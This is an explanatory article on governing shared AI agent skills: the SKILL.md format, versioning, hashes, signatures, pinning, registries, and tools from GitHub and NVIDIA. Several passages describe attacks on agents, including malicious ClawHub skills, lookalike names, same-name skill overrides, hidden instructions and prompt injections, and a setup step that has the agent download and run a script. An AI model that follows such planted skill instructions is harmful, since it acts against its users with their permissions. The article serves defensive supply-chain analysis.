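# Governing the skills that AI agents share: versioning, retirement and safety auditing

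## What agent skills are and how they reach an agent

An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads to carry out a particular kind of task. One person or company writes the package and others install it, much as programmers install software libraries. A skill might contain a firm's rules for reports, a method for filling in PDF forms, or the steps for putting a web application online.

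Many skills now share one format, in which a skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the format on October 16, 2025, in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. On December 18, in *Skills for organizations, partners, the ecosystem*, it announced that it had published the format as an open standard, intended to let the same skill work on other makers' platforms. Microsoft, for example, documents how developers can load SKILL.md folders into their own agents.

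Skills address the complaint that agents do not accumulate experience. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a systematisation of the research on skills, that an agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times starts on the next one from scratch. A skill keeps the procedure in files outside the model, where people can read and change it without any retraining. Jiang and colleagues cite the SkillsBench benchmark, on which skills curated by people raised agents' pass rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills that the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

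### One invoice, four terms

Suppose a supplier's invoice arrives at a small firm as a PDF, and someone asks an AI system to enter it in the accounts.

An agent is a language model, with a program around it, that pursues a goal over many steps, alternating between reasoning and calls to outside functions. The program has access to the firm's files, passwords and network. An agent program that loads a skill and acts with its own permissions is called the skill's host agent.

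A tool is a single operation the agent can call, such as reading the PDF, looking up a purchase order, or saving a bill in the accounts.

The purchase-order and billing tools might well come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard for connecting AI systems to data and software. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for writing a custom connection to every data source. An MCP server can run on the user's machine or a remote one, so the maker of the accounting software could host it. Each tool has a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the language model determines when to call them.

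The skill adds the firm's procedure for dealing with suppliers, which none of these tools contains. An invoice skill might instruct the agent to extract the supplier, date and amount, find the matching purchase order, run a bundled script that checks the tax, save the bill as a draft if the figures agree, and ask a human if they differ by more than two percent. The skill uses the tools but specifies the order of the steps, the conditions and when to stop. Jiang and colleagues compare a tool to a system call, which requests one operation from the operating system, and a skill to a library routine built from many such calls.

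The boundary between tools and skills is not always this clear. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classes a plain web-search function as a tool, but as a skill once someone has wrapped it in logic that inspects error codes and falls back to an archived copy when a page times out. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) draws the line by history instead of structure. The same Python function is a tool if a developer supplies it ready-made, and a skill if the agent proposed it, revises it from experience and maintains it. The structural distinction is more useful for governance, because a deployer (the person or organisation that installs skills and runs the agent) can see what a package contains but often cannot see how it was developed.

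Li also finds that researchers use the word "skill" for at least six different things:

- executable code, such as a library of functions
- short lessons in natural language
- SKILL.md packages
- adjustments to a model's weights
- stored records of past episodes
- labels that merely declare what an agent can do

From here on, "skill" means a package of instructions and optional files, as in the SKILL.md format. Trained weights raise different problems because nobody can audit them by reading or move them to an unrelated model.

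### A definition in four parts

Jiang and colleagues define a skill as a tuple

$$S = (C, \pi, T, R).$$

Write $O$ for what the agent can observe, $G$ for its possible goals, $H$ for the history of the interaction so far, $A$ for the basic actions open to it and $\Sigma$ for the library of available skills. The four parts are then:

- $C: O \times G \to \{0,1\}$, the applicability condition. It settles whether the skill fits the situation. For the invoice skill, $C$ is 1 when the document is a supplier's invoice and the user wants it in the accounts.
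- $\pi: O \times H \to A \cup \Sigma$, the policy. This is the procedure itself, which yields the next action, or another skill to invoke, from what the agent observes and has done. It can consist of prose, code, a trained controller or a mixture.
- $T: O \times H \times G \to \{0,1\}$, the termination condition. It settles when the skill has finished, successfully or not. The invoice skill is finished when the draft bill exists or a human has taken over.
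- $R$ = (name, params, returns), the interface: what the skill is called, which inputs it takes and what it hands back.

Most of this comes from the "options" framework in reinforcement learning, where an option is a reusable stretch of behaviour with a starting condition, a policy and a stopping condition. Jiang and colleagues add $R$ because agents and other skills must be able to call a skill by name. They justify each part by describing a skill that lacks it. Without $C$, the skill cannot be matched to a situation, and without $T$, its caller cannot tell when to resume. Without $R$, a program has nothing to call, and without $\pi$, the skill is only a label.

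Badhe and colleagues instead use a six-part definition, which includes the tools a skill needs and the effects it should have but no separate termination condition or callable interface. The choice between the two definitions matters less than how little of either appears explicitly in actual skills. In a SKILL.md package, the description serves as $C$ and the body of the file serves as $\pi$. The format requires only a name and a description, and has no field for $T$ or for the inputs and outputs in $R$. An author can describe these in the prose, but otherwise the model has to infer when the job is done. Jiang and colleagues' definition allows this by letting $C$ and $T$ sit outside the skill, but an auditor then has less to test against.

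### From author to action

An author can write a skill's SKILL.md file by hand or have an agent draft it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills* describes a skill that has the agent ask about the user's workflow and then generate the folder for a new skill.

The author, or whoever else releases the skill, is its publisher. The publisher puts the folder where others can get it, often in a registry, which is a public or private catalogue where people find and install skills or MCP servers. The MCP Registry, which Model Context Protocol (2025) announced in September 2025, lists information about servers, while their code sits in general software registries such as npm and PyPI. ClawHub, the community registry for the OpenClaw agent framework, lists skills. According to Jiang and colleagues, it grew to more than 10,700 skills within weeks of its launch, and attackers in the ClawHavoc campaign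 contributed nearly 1,200 malicious ones.

A skill can also reach an agent without a registry. Administrators of Anthropic's business plans can switch a skill on for everyone in an organisation, and users can copy a skill's folder by hand. A code repository can also include skills, so a programmer who downloads the project gets them with the code.

Installing a skill in this format means placing its folder where the host agent looks for skills. The Agent Skills project, which maintains the format, has a guide for makers of host agents. According to the guide, the host agent starts each session by scanning certain user and project directories for folders that contain a SKILL.md file. If two skills have the same name, the project's skill overrides the user's. A stranger's repository could therefore replace a skill that the user trusts with another of the same name. The guide recommends logging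 a warning when this happens and loading a project's skills only after the user has marked the project as trusted, but neither safeguard is part of the format.

Skills then load in three stages, which the project calls progressive disclosure, to save space in the context window. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in word fragments called tokens.

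1. At startup the host agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into the context. Agent Skills' *Specification* puts the cost at about 100 tokens per skill.
2. When a skill appears relevant, the full text of its SKILL.md file enters the context. The specification recommends keeping this under 5,000 tokens.
3. Further files in the folder, such as reference documents or scripts, come into play only if the task calls for them.

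In most host agents, the model decides whether to start the second stage by comparing the task with the skill descriptions, and no rule or keyword triggers it. Users can usually also call up a skill by typing its name. A vague description may mean the skill never loads, and one that is too broad may cause it to load for tasks it does not suit.

Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF forms. The context begins with general instructions, the list of skills and the user's message. Claude reads the skill's main file, SKILL.md, finds that the instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, and reads that too before starting the task. The package also includes a Python script that extracts the fields from a form, and Claude can run it without loading either the script or the PDF into the context. This is efficient and more repeatable than having the model improvise, but it lets an agent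 run code that its model has never read. A user who reads only the description, or even the whole SKILL.md file, has not seen everything the skill can do.

In the last step, the skill acts with the host agent's permissions. If the agent can read the firm's payroll files and send web requests, the invoice skill in effect can too, although it needs to do neither. Jiang and colleagues note that a malicious or compromised package can take any action the agent's permissions allow. Some host agents require an extra step before a skill can act. Microsoft's framework, for example, requires the developer to supply a separate runner before scripts from skill folders can execute. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly, starting with the bundled files and any instructions to connect to outside networks.

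### Two forms of composition

Few real tasks need only one skill, and composition, the combined use of several, takes two forms.

In the first, one skill calls another. The definition above allows this because the policy $\pi$ can return either a basic action or a skill from the library $\Sigma$. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a skill for deploying a web application calls skills for setting up a database and configuring a server, and these call smaller ones. An invoice skill might likewise call a currency-conversion skill. The author of the outer skill at least knows that the inner one exists, and a reviewer can diagram the chain of calls. However, the SKILL.md format has no field for declaring such a dependency, so the call may appear only as a sentence in the instructions.

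In the second form, several skills share a session. Anthropic advertises that skills "stack together" and that Claude identifies which ones a task needs and coordinates them. The firm's agent might load the invoice skill, then a skill for writing to suppliers, then one for filing documents, each from a different publisher with no knowledge of the other two. All three sets of instructions are then in the same context, and they tend to stay there because the Agent Skills guide recommends protecting skill text when the host agent trims older parts of a long conversation. A few host agents can instead run a skill in a separate session and return only a summary.

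Jiang and colleagues found that when two skills fit the same situation but give different instructions, current systems have no explicit policy for resolving the conflict and rely on similarity rankings or the model's ad hoc judgement. Because the skills are combined at run time, perhaps no author or reviewer has ever considered them together.

### Versions, hashes and signatures

Software engineers have long had to keep track of components that other people write and change, and the discussion of skills borrows their vocabulary.

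A version is a particular state of a skill, usually labeled with a number such as 1.2.0. The publisher chooses the number, and nothing forces them to change it when the files change.

A content hash is a short value computed from a file's bytes, so it does not depend on the publisher's care. In practice, any change to the file, even to a single comma, produces a different value. *Agent Skills discovery*, from specification.website, describes a draft convention for publishing skills on websites. The convention lists a hash for every skill and requires the publisher to recompute it whenever the skill changes. A hash covers only the bytes it was computed from, so a hash of SKILL.md alone would not reveal a change to a script in the same folder.

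A signature ties those bytes to a publisher. The publisher signs them with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this content. This establishes the content's origin and integrity but not its safety, since an attacker can also sign a malicious skill.

Pinning means fixing an installation to one exact version until someone decides to change it. Jiang and colleagues recommend pinning over following the latest release, because a compromised update would otherwise spread to every user automatically. A lockfile makes pinning practical for many components at once. It lists the exact version of each component, usually with its hash, so that a second machine installs the same files as the first.

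When a skill is just a folder on disk, even the instructions an agent is currently following can be uncertain. The Agent Skills guide lets host agents read the instructions either once at startup or each time the skill is activated. Rereading at each activation picks up any edits made in between, so an agent could follow two different texts under the same skill name on the same day.

A firm that lets an agent enter its invoices using someone else's skill therefore needs to know which version is running, when to retire it, and who has checked it, both alone and together with the other skills the agent loads. Retirement matters because the accounting software, the tax rules and the underlying model will all change while the skill's folder stays the same.

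## The case for a minimal format

The design of the Agent Skills format reflects the view that a shared format should hold only what an agent needs to find and load a skill. The format therefore leaves governance, including the firm's questions about its invoice skill, to the products that run skills, the registries that distribute them and the people who install them.

### Six fields

A SKILL.md file starts with a block of labelled values, called the frontmatter, followed by instructions in prose. As of October 2026, the Agent Skills specification defines six frontmatter fields.

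| Field | Status | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `name` | required | Up to 64 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, matching the folder's name |
| `description` | required | Up to 1,024 characters on what the skill does and when to use it |
| `license` | optional | The name of a licence, or of a bundled licence file |
| `compatibility` | optional | Up to 500 characters on the environment the skill needs, such as certain programs or network access |
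| `metadata` | optional | Any further pairs of labels and text values |
| `allowed-tools` | optional, experimental | Tools pre-approved for the skill |

The word "version" appears only in an example, where a sample skill has `version: "1.0"` in its metadata. No product has to read this field. The project's validation program checks the frontmatter and the naming rules, so a skill without a version passes.

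The field closest to a safety control is `allowed-tools`, and its meaning is unclear. "Pre-approved" suggests that the host agent may run the listed tools without asking the user each time, but the text does not require it to block other tools. But Kin Lane (2026), in *Weekly API Evangelist Governance (Guidance) For March 12th, 2026*, a survey of eight skill repositories, describes the field in Postman's skills as a whitelist of the tools each skill can invoke. The list therefore gives the invoice skill more freedom if the host agent uses it to skip approval prompts, but less if the host agent uses it as a whitelist.

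The day after Anthropic announced the standard, the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also "quite heavily under-specified", citing the `metadata` and `allowed-tools` fields. The wording he quoted for both fields was still in place in October 2026. The specification itself has no version number, so toolmakers have no official label for the edition they support. The maintainers of SkDD, a project with its own command for validating skills, keep a numbered copy of the specification to test against.

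### What has no field

The invoice skill depends on tools for looking up purchase orders and saving bills. In the talk *Distributing MCP Servers With OCI To Power Agent Skills*, Docker engineer Bobby House points out that a skill refers to such tools by name while MCP servers provide them, so somebody has to manage the servers as dependencies. An author can mention a server under `compatibility` or in the instructions, but an installer cannot reliably act on a sentence. The `metadata` field is little help because it accepts only text values, so an author would have to put a list of dependencies and versions into one string.

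The format also has no place for a deprecation notice or the name of a successor. It has no signature field, and an `author` entry under `metadata` is unverified text. No field can restrict the skill to certain files or network addresses.

Some of these omissions make technical sense. A publisher usually decides to deprecate a skill after releasing it. Adding the notice to SKILL.md would change the file's hash, and only people who fetched the new copy would see it. But a registry can mark a release as deprecated without changing the release itself. A signature has to cover the finished files, so it fits more naturally beside them than inside one of them. The host agent holds the permissions, so only it or the system it runs on can limit them.

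This reasoning does not justify leaving out versions and dependencies. A skill's author knows both when writing it, and both are useful to anyone who receives a copy of the folder, wherever it came from.

### The maintainers' reasons

In the Agent Skills contributing guide, as it stood in May 2026, the maintainers argue for keeping the format minimal. They say that adding to a specification is much easier than removing from it, and that everyone who implements the format must understand and support each new feature. Their rule is "When in doubt, leave it out." They ask for proposals that address problems people have met in real implementations, and they consider large redesigns premature.

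This caution guards against early lock-in. If the first release had defined a permission language that most host agents could not enforce, skill authors would have used it, users would have relied on it, and the maintainers could not have withdrawn it without breaking published skills. But requiring evidence that developers have already met a problem favours features whose absence annoys them every day. There may be no evidence of the need to disable a harmful skill on thousands of machines until somebody has to do it.

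The other reason for a minimal format is that it makes skills easy to write. According to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026), the simplicity is deliberate. People can keep skills in Git, programmers' version-control system, or in Google Drive, and product managers and analysts can make and test a first skill in under 30 minutes with a guided tool. An accounts clerk who knows when an invoice needs a human's approval can write that rule down without learning how software releases work. This is a good argument against requiring a version number, but a poor one against defining an optional field, which the clerk could ignore. The case against optional fields has to rest on the burden to implementers, which is small for a line of text that a product only has to display.

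Some authors keep careful records anyway. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), from George Washington University's open-source programme office (GW OSPO), describes a scientific-writing review skill that others have copied more than a hundred times. Duncan Brown of Syracuse University adapted it for physics, gave his version a number and recorded in a history file how he had derived it, though no field in the format prompted him to do either. However, a deployer most needs such records for skills whose authors are less careful than Brown.

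GW OSPO disagrees with the maintainers about timing. Community directories had indexed roughly 1.9 million public skills by August 2026, and the office argues that setting conventions now will be simpler than retrofitting them across millions of files later. It also notes that Anthropic still stewards the format. Proposals go to a GitHub discussion thread, and there is no technical charter or release schedule, so a promise to add things later has no date or settled procedure.

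The weight of each side's argument depends on the field. Products still differ in how they handle permissions, so a common permission scheme could easily turn out to be the wrong one. An optional text field for the version is much less risky, even if nobody has agreed on what counts as a major change to a page of instructions. Each month of delay also adds more skills that lack the field.

### What converged and what did not

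The minimal format has done well on portability. GW OSPO counts a few dozen products that implement it, including OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Product makers have little to build, since a skill needs only two short fields and a folder to load.

Lane also found that the repositories he surveyed had settled on much the same conventions inside the skill folder, although the specification requires few of them. Every repository with complex skills put longer documentation in a separate subdirectory. He credits the specification with getting a lot right "by leaving things out".

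Other findings in the same survey are less favorable to the minimal view. Vendors had chosen incompatible ways to group, version and describe their skills in manifests, the files that list what a repository contains. Anthropic used a file called `marketplace.json`, Cloudflare supplied separate manifests for two products, and Postman had none. OpenAI put each skill's MCP dependencies in a second file of its own design. A tool that works with several repositories therefore has to support several structures.

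A likely explanation is that models can handle more variation than installers. A model can work with an unfamiliar folder layout, so small differences there do little harm and authors can copy whatever works. An installer needs the version to be in a specific field. If this is right, leaving the format open works well for the instructions but badly for the data that governance depends on.

Even the instructions do not always work unchanged across products. According to Lane, Vercel's deployment skill has separate branches for Claude Code, claude.ai and Codex because each runs commands in a different environment. All three can load the file, but its author still had to know about each one.

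### Controls built on top

Supporters of a small format can point to the controls that others have added around it. Stacklok's *Understanding skills* describes a registry that requires a version for every published skill and marks it as active, deprecated or archived. Anthropic's API, as documented in October 2025, identifies each uploaded version of a skill by a timestamp. Claude Code lets authors declare dependencies and acceptable version ranges in the manifest of a plugin, a larger package that can contain skills. GitHub (2026) has added commands that pin skills and write their source into the frontmatter. A company with strict requirements can therefore choose a strict registry without preventing hobbyists from simply sharing a folder.

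Problems arise when a skill leaves the system that tracked it. The same invoice skill might be "1.0" in its metadata, 1.0.0 in one registry and a sixteen-digit timestamp in Anthropic's system, and the format provides no way to tell that the files are the same. Stacklok's example places `version` at the top level of the frontmatter, where the specification defines no such field. *Frontmatter Compatibility*, a tool's documentation, warns that standard-compliant tools silently ignore a version placed there and advises authors to move it into the metadata. A reply in *Skill-indexer*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, acknowledges that Cursor's plugins provide versioning within Cursor but don't solve the problem across products.

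Joost, a blogger who publishes skills to accompany his articles, updated a skill and had no way to notify his other machines that their copies were out of date. If an author cannot keep track of his own skill on his own computers, a firm that copied it from him has little chance of keeping track of its copy.

In August 2026, maintainers from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel faced the same design choice with Agent Plugins 1.0, a specification for packaging skills and MCP server settings together. Writing for its steering committee, Harald Kirschner (2026) explains in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* that the specification deliberately leaves distribution, permissions, publisher identity and signatures out of the shared format. New features should start from a concrete need across products and evidence that implementers will give them the same meaning. Google joined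 the group, and its engineers Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) defend this restraint in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, arguing that a code editor, a command-line program and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. For example, an approval screen that suits a lone programmer may be useless to a bank.

Several competitors reached the same conclusion, which is some evidence for it. But they also make the products that keep control under this arrangement, so their agreement is partly self-interested.

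Even this group went further than Agent Skills on versions. The Agent Plugins manifest permits ten fields, including an optional `version`, for which the specification recommends semantic versioning (three-part numbers whose first part changes when compatibility breaks). Every manifest must also declare which edition of the specification it follows. The manifest still has no field for dependencies, deprecation or signatures, though according to API Evangelist's *Agent Plugins*, the project lists signature checks and dependency resolution as open matters. The version applies to the plugin as a whole, and the specification defers to Agent Skills for the skills inside it. Hou and colleagues advise people with a single skill not to make a plugin, so only the Agent Skills rules would apply to that skill.

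### Whether agents can absorb changes

A more radical defence of the minimal format is that agents need less version discipline than ordinary programs do. Nathan Booker made a form of this argument to Lane in the summer of 2026, about the interfaces that MCP servers offer to agents. In conventional software, a breaking change is one that stops existing client programs from working. Booker suggested that this category may no longer apply when the client can reason, because an agent can adjust to a changed interface much as a person adjusts to a redesigned one. Publishers could then change their interfaces much faster.

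Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, partly accepts this, agreeing that if a field's name changes from "qty" to "quantity", a hand-written program fails and an agent carries on. But he argues that agents cope worse than people with changes of meaning, price or permission. A person who meets an unexpected charge, a new usage limit or a withdrawn permission complains to someone, whereas an agent may retry, do a poorer job, or quietly stop producing a result that somebody depends on.

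Changes of meaning are especially hard to spot because the model reads a tool's description when deciding which tool to call. Rewording the description can change the behaviour of every agent that uses the tool, and checks that compare only the interface's structure will miss the change. Lane adds that MCP's own maintainers promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a protocol feature, rather than relying on agents to cope.

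Lane has no experiment comparing how agents and people respond to such changes, so "worse" is a judgement based on how these systems work. But his point about wording applies more strongly to skills than to tools, because a skill consists largely of instructions. Suppose a publisher raises the invoice skill's threshold for asking a human from two percent to five. The agent will follow the new rule, and the firm will start paying bills it used to question. The agent's ability to work around failures won't protect the firm, because nothing has failed.

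Lane also describes a Cloudflare feature that lets administrators rename and redescribe tools on servers they do not own. This fits the minimal view's prediction that deployers will add the control they need. Lane expects the result to be thousands of private variants, with no shared account of what the tools do.

Booker's argument also leaves out one use of version numbers. Even if an agent adapted perfectly to every change, the firm would still need to know which text the agent had followed on the day of a wrong payment.

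## The case for treating skills as software packages

Package managers, the programs that install software libraries, already keep the kind of record a firm would need if an AI agent's invoice skill led to a wrong payment. A programmer can usually find out which version of each library a project used on a given day. Many engineers therefore want to treat the invoice skill as a dependency, since a stranger writes it, the firm installs it, and the publisher can change it later. They think skills need the controls that package ecosystems already have, many of which became standard only after something went wrong.

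Until recently, according to Vaughan (2026) in *gh skill*, people commonly installed a skill by cloning a repository and copying the folder by hand. They had to remember where it came from if they wanted an update, and they took its integrity on trust. Vaughan considers this adequate for one developer with a few personal skills, but not for a team running twenty skills on four different agent products.

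### What went wrong with packages

In March 2016, after a dispute over a package name, the programmer Azer Koçulu withdrew more than 250 of his packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript. One of them, left-pad, was eleven lines of code that added characters to the start of text. So many other packages relied on it, often through a chain of other packages, that builds failed around the world. npm restored left-pad the same day and soon restricted authors' ability to withdraw published packages.

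The event-stream theft of 2018 began when Dominic Tarr, who had lost interest in the npm library he had written, gave publishing rights to a volunteer who offered to take over. The volunteer added a small new dependency, and a later version of that dependency contained code for stealing bitcoin from users of one wallet application. npm already had lockfiles, which kept existing projects on older versions, and an audit command, which compared a project's dependencies with published security advisories. The theft became a standard argument for using both.

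In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. It searched infected machines for publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of several hundred of the victims' packages. GitHub, which owns npm, responded with plans for stricter publishing rules, including two-factor authentication, short-lived access tokens and wider use of trusted publishing. With trusted publishing, a build service proves its identity for each release, so there is no long-lived token to steal.

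A skill is less vulnerable than a library to the left-pad problem. Installing a skill copies its folder, so existing copies of the invoice skill would keep working if its publisher deleted the original. Only new installations would fail. But a careless handover or a stolen credential is as dangerous for a skill as for a library.

According to Jiang and colleagues, attackers on ClawHub cloned popular skills under nearly identical names, so they did not need to take over a trusted skill. A single account published 677 of the 1,184 malicious packages. The registry initially had no signing, dependency auditing or automated scanning. Jiang and colleagues put its malicious-skill rate at 36.8 percent, orders of magnitude above npm's, but they first describe that figure as the share of skills with at least one security flaw. If their count of malicious skills and the registry's reported size of 10,700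 are from the same period, the rate was about 11 percent, which is still very high for a public registry.

### Four recommended mechanisms

Jiang and colleagues recommend four mechanisms for skills that people obtain from marketplaces:

- **Provenance signing:** the author signs each package.
- **Dependency auditing:** someone maintains a graph of the other skills, tools and services that a skill relies on, and checks it for known vulnerabilities.
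- **Continuous monitoring:** the deployer watches for unexpected tool calls, heavy resource use or access outside the skill's scope, even after a successful review.
- **Version pinning:** users install exact versions.

Signing, auditing and pinning come from package ecosystems and mostly happen before a skill runs. Monitoring is meant to catch what they miss. Jiang and colleagues propose that an alert could move a skill to a lower trust tier, where, for example, a user has to approve each action.

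### Pinning and what it depends on

On GitHub, publishers usually mark a release with a tag, a name such as v1.2.0 attached to one recorded state of the repository. The owner, or someone who has stolen the owner's credentials, can ordinarily move the tag to different files. A firm that had pinned its invoice skill to v1.2.0 could then install different instructions under the same version number.

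Immutable releases prevent this. GitHub made them available to all users in October 2025 (*Immutable releases are now generally available*, 2025). Publishing an immutable release locks its tag to one commit, a recorded state of the files, and blocks changes to any attached files. GitHub's *Immutable releases* adds that a publisher can delete the release but cannot reuse its tag name, even after deleting the repository and creating another with the same name. Version 1.2.0 therefore keeps its original content for as long as it exists. But immutability also prevents changes to a malicious release. Pinning has further weaknesses when a skill's surroundings change.

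A lockfile applies the same idea to every installed component. The Agent Skills format has none, but some installers have made their own. For example, skillctl records each skill's source hash in `.skills.toml`, which teams store with their code. In June 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-74p7-6h78-gw8p* (2026) described a critical flaw in how skillctl used that file. The program passed the recorded value to git without checking that it was a hash, so an attacker who got an edited `.skills.toml` accepted into a project could insert command options instead. The developers have fixed the flaw, but a lockfile still needs as much review as the skills it lists.

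Websites that publish skills can offer a simpler check. Under the draft convention that specification.website describes, a compliant client rejects a downloaded skill if its SHA-256 hash (a widely used type of content hash) does not match the one in the site's index. If the site packs a skill as an archive, the hash covers everything in the archive. The check catches corrupted downloads and files that someone changed without updating the index. It does little against an intruder who can rewrite both the skill and the index, although a deployer who had saved the old hash would see that something had changed.

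### Signatures and build provenance

If a publisher signs its files, an intruder on its website also needs its secret key to pass off a fake file. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, was designed so that publishers don't have to keep such keys safe for years. The signer logs in through an existing account or build service, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a temporary key. The certificate expires within minutes, and a public log records the signature. To verify the file later, a user checks that the signature matches it, that the certificate names the expected signer, and that the log contains the entry.

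Anyone checking a skill's signature has to know who should have signed it. An attacker could clone an invoice skill, give it a nearly identical name and sign it with a valid signature. Even the right signer may publish something harmful, as event-stream's new maintainer did after the original author voluntarily gave him publishing rights.

Build provenance is a record of how a finished file was produced from its source. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that specifies these records and grades how well they resist forgery. The first build level requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third requires that service to isolate builds so that even the project's own developers would struggle to falsify the record. GitHub produces signed provenance for its own command-line program and says this provenance traces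 each release to the repository, the revision and the build instructions.

Build provenance is valuable for compiled software because users cannot read the source code in the finished program. But most skills have no build step, since the publisher distributes the same text and scripts that the author wrote. For these, build provenance adds little to a record of the repository and commit. It becomes more useful when an automated process assembles the skill, for example by turning product documentation into a SKILL.md file. Even then, accurate provenance does not make a skill safe if its source is malicious.

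The programs that check these records can also have security flaws. Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists security fixes to GitHub's command for verifying provenance. Until a fix in July 2026, a repository with a lookalike name could pass as the trusted signer. Until a second fix in September, the command could accept a record signed by the wrong workflow in the right repository if that workflow's path began with the expected path.

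### Dependency lists and advisories

When someone discovers a flaw in a component, users can check a dependency list to see whether they are affected. This works for part of the invoice skill, because ordinary scanners can look up any Python libraries that its tax script imports from PyPI. However, the skill may also rely on the purchase-order tool, the currency-conversion skill or the tax office's website. The format has no field for these, so a scanner could miss them.

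A vulnerability advisory identifies a component and the versions that contain a particular flaw. The skill ecosystem already has some advisories, but they cover the software around the skills. GitLab's *GHSA-6xx4-9wp6-65p7* (2026) concerns skilo, a program that installs skills. A malicious skill could include a file called `reference.txt` that was a link to the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. The installer would follow the link and copy the key into the skill's folder.

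An advisory of this kind works because skilo has a name and version numbers that a scanner can match. A similar warning about the invoice skill would miss many copies, because users may have renamed or adapted it and some copies may have no version number. Advisories also cover only reported flaws, so a skill without one may never have been reviewed.

### GitHub's gh skill

GitHub launched `gh skill` in April 2026 as a preview feature of its command-line program, with commands to find, inspect, install, update and publish skills. When the program installs a skill, it writes the source repository, the tag or commit, and a tree hash into the frontmatter of SKILL.md. Git computes a tree hash from the names and hashes of everything in a folder, so a change to a bundled script changes the hash even if SKILL.md stays the same.

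The program checks for updates by comparing the recorded tree hash with the one in the source repository, so it can detect new content even when the publisher hasn't changed the version number. But according to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the comparison uses the hash in the frontmatter, so it would not detect edits to a script in the installed copy. A forced update restores edited files to their original content but leaves any files added to the folder.

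Pinning a skill to a version is optional. According to GitHub's *gh-skill-install* manual page from June 2026, a user who names no version gets the latest tagged release or, if the repository has none, the newest content of its default branch. Updates skip pinned skills.

GitHub claims that with immutable releases, users who pin to a tag are "fully protected" if someone takes over the publisher's repository. This is reasonable for the pinned release, which the intruder cannot alter. But publishers do not have to make their releases immutable, and an intruder can still publish a new release, which users without a pin could receive at their next update. To check that a release is genuine, users have to run a separate command, described in GitHub's *Verifying the integrity of a release*.

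GitHub calls the data in the frontmatter "portable provenance" because it stays with the skill when someone copies the folder to another project. This would help Joost, who had no way to tell which of his machines held an outdated copy. However, the data is unsigned text that anyone can edit, so it doesn't prove by itself where the skill came from. A deployer can check it by going to the repository it names and comparing the hashes.

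GitHub also warns that it does not verify these skills and that they may contain malicious scripts, hidden instructions or prompt injections (text written to make a model act against its user's wishes). It recommends reading a skill with the preview command before installing it. Previewing was also risky until July 2026. Releasebot lists the preview command among several that printed outside text without neutralising control codes, so a malicious skill could send commands to the reader's terminal, the window in which the program runs.

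### NVIDIA's verified skills

The chipmaker NVIDIA has gone further with the skills it publishes for its own products. In May 2026, it announced "verified" skills, meaning skills it had catalogued, scanned, signed and documented. By August, it had added a test of whether agents do better with the skill than without it.

Each skill begins with the product team responsible for it. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, looks for ordinary software problems, such as vulnerable dependencies and code that reads passwords. It also looks for problems specific to agents, such as hidden instructions or a mismatch between a skill's stated purpose and its files. The publisher then resolves or accepts the findings, completes a document called a skill card, and signs the folder.

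The signature is a separate file in the skill's folder. It follows OpenSSF Model Signing, a format that NVIDIA has used for its published models since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the format extends Sigstore-style signatures from single files to whole directories. To check a skill, a user needs the folder, the signature and NVIDIA's root certificate. A strict check fails if anyone has changed or added a file, so it would catch the extra files that a forced `gh skill` update leaves behind.

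Some details of NVIDIA's procedure weaken the signature check. The sample commands in its announcement include an option to ignore unsigned files, although the signing guide recommends strict checks for production. An added script would go unnoticed with that option. The guide also tells users to download the root certificate from the GitHub repository that holds the skills. An intruder who controlled the repository could replace both the certificate and the skills, and a first-time user's check would still succeed. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* says that the security scan omits certain directories, while the signature covers the whole folder, so a valid signature can cover files that the scan never examined.

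The skill card lists the owner, licence, dependencies, known limitations and risks. In NVIDIA's example, a developer who wants to install its skill for planning delivery routes needs to know who wrote the skill, what it accesses besides the route-planning service, and whether anyone has tested the underlying optimiser on real routing problems. NVIDIA claims the card covers all three, so nobody has to audit the skill by hand at each installation.

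That claim goes too far. The card is the publisher's own account of the skill, and NVIDIA offers a generator that can fill in every required field for a human to verify. Signing the folder shows that NVIDIA vouches for the card, but the card can still contain errors. In its signing guide, NVIDIA is more cautious, telling users to review both the card and the scan report before enabling a skill.

NVIDIA's signatures also conflict with `gh skill`, which writes its tracking data into SKILL.md, a file the signature covers. A deployer who installs an NVIDIA skill with `gh skill` and then checks the installed folder, as NVIDIA advises, should see the check fail even though nobody has tampered with the skill. Checking before installation avoids the false alarm but leaves the installed copy unchecked.

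### Where prose strains the comparison

Skills most resemble packages in their bundled scripts and their distribution. A Python script is the same kind of object in a skill as in a library, so programmers can analyse, test and isolate it with existing tools. Skill registries also face the same kinds of fraud as package registries. According to Jiang and colleagues, ClawHub's most-downloaded skill reached that rank partly through 4,000 faked downloads.

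The comparison with software packages is weaker for a skill's instructions, because an agent acts on the text of SKILL.md, whereas a library's documentation has no effect when the library runs. In some of the ClawHub attacks, the harmful step was a setup instruction to download and run a script. Jiang and colleagues observe that code can be automatically analyzed, unit tested and isolated, while all three are difficult with natural language. Skills written in natural language are therefore the hardest to govern, even though they are the easiest to write.

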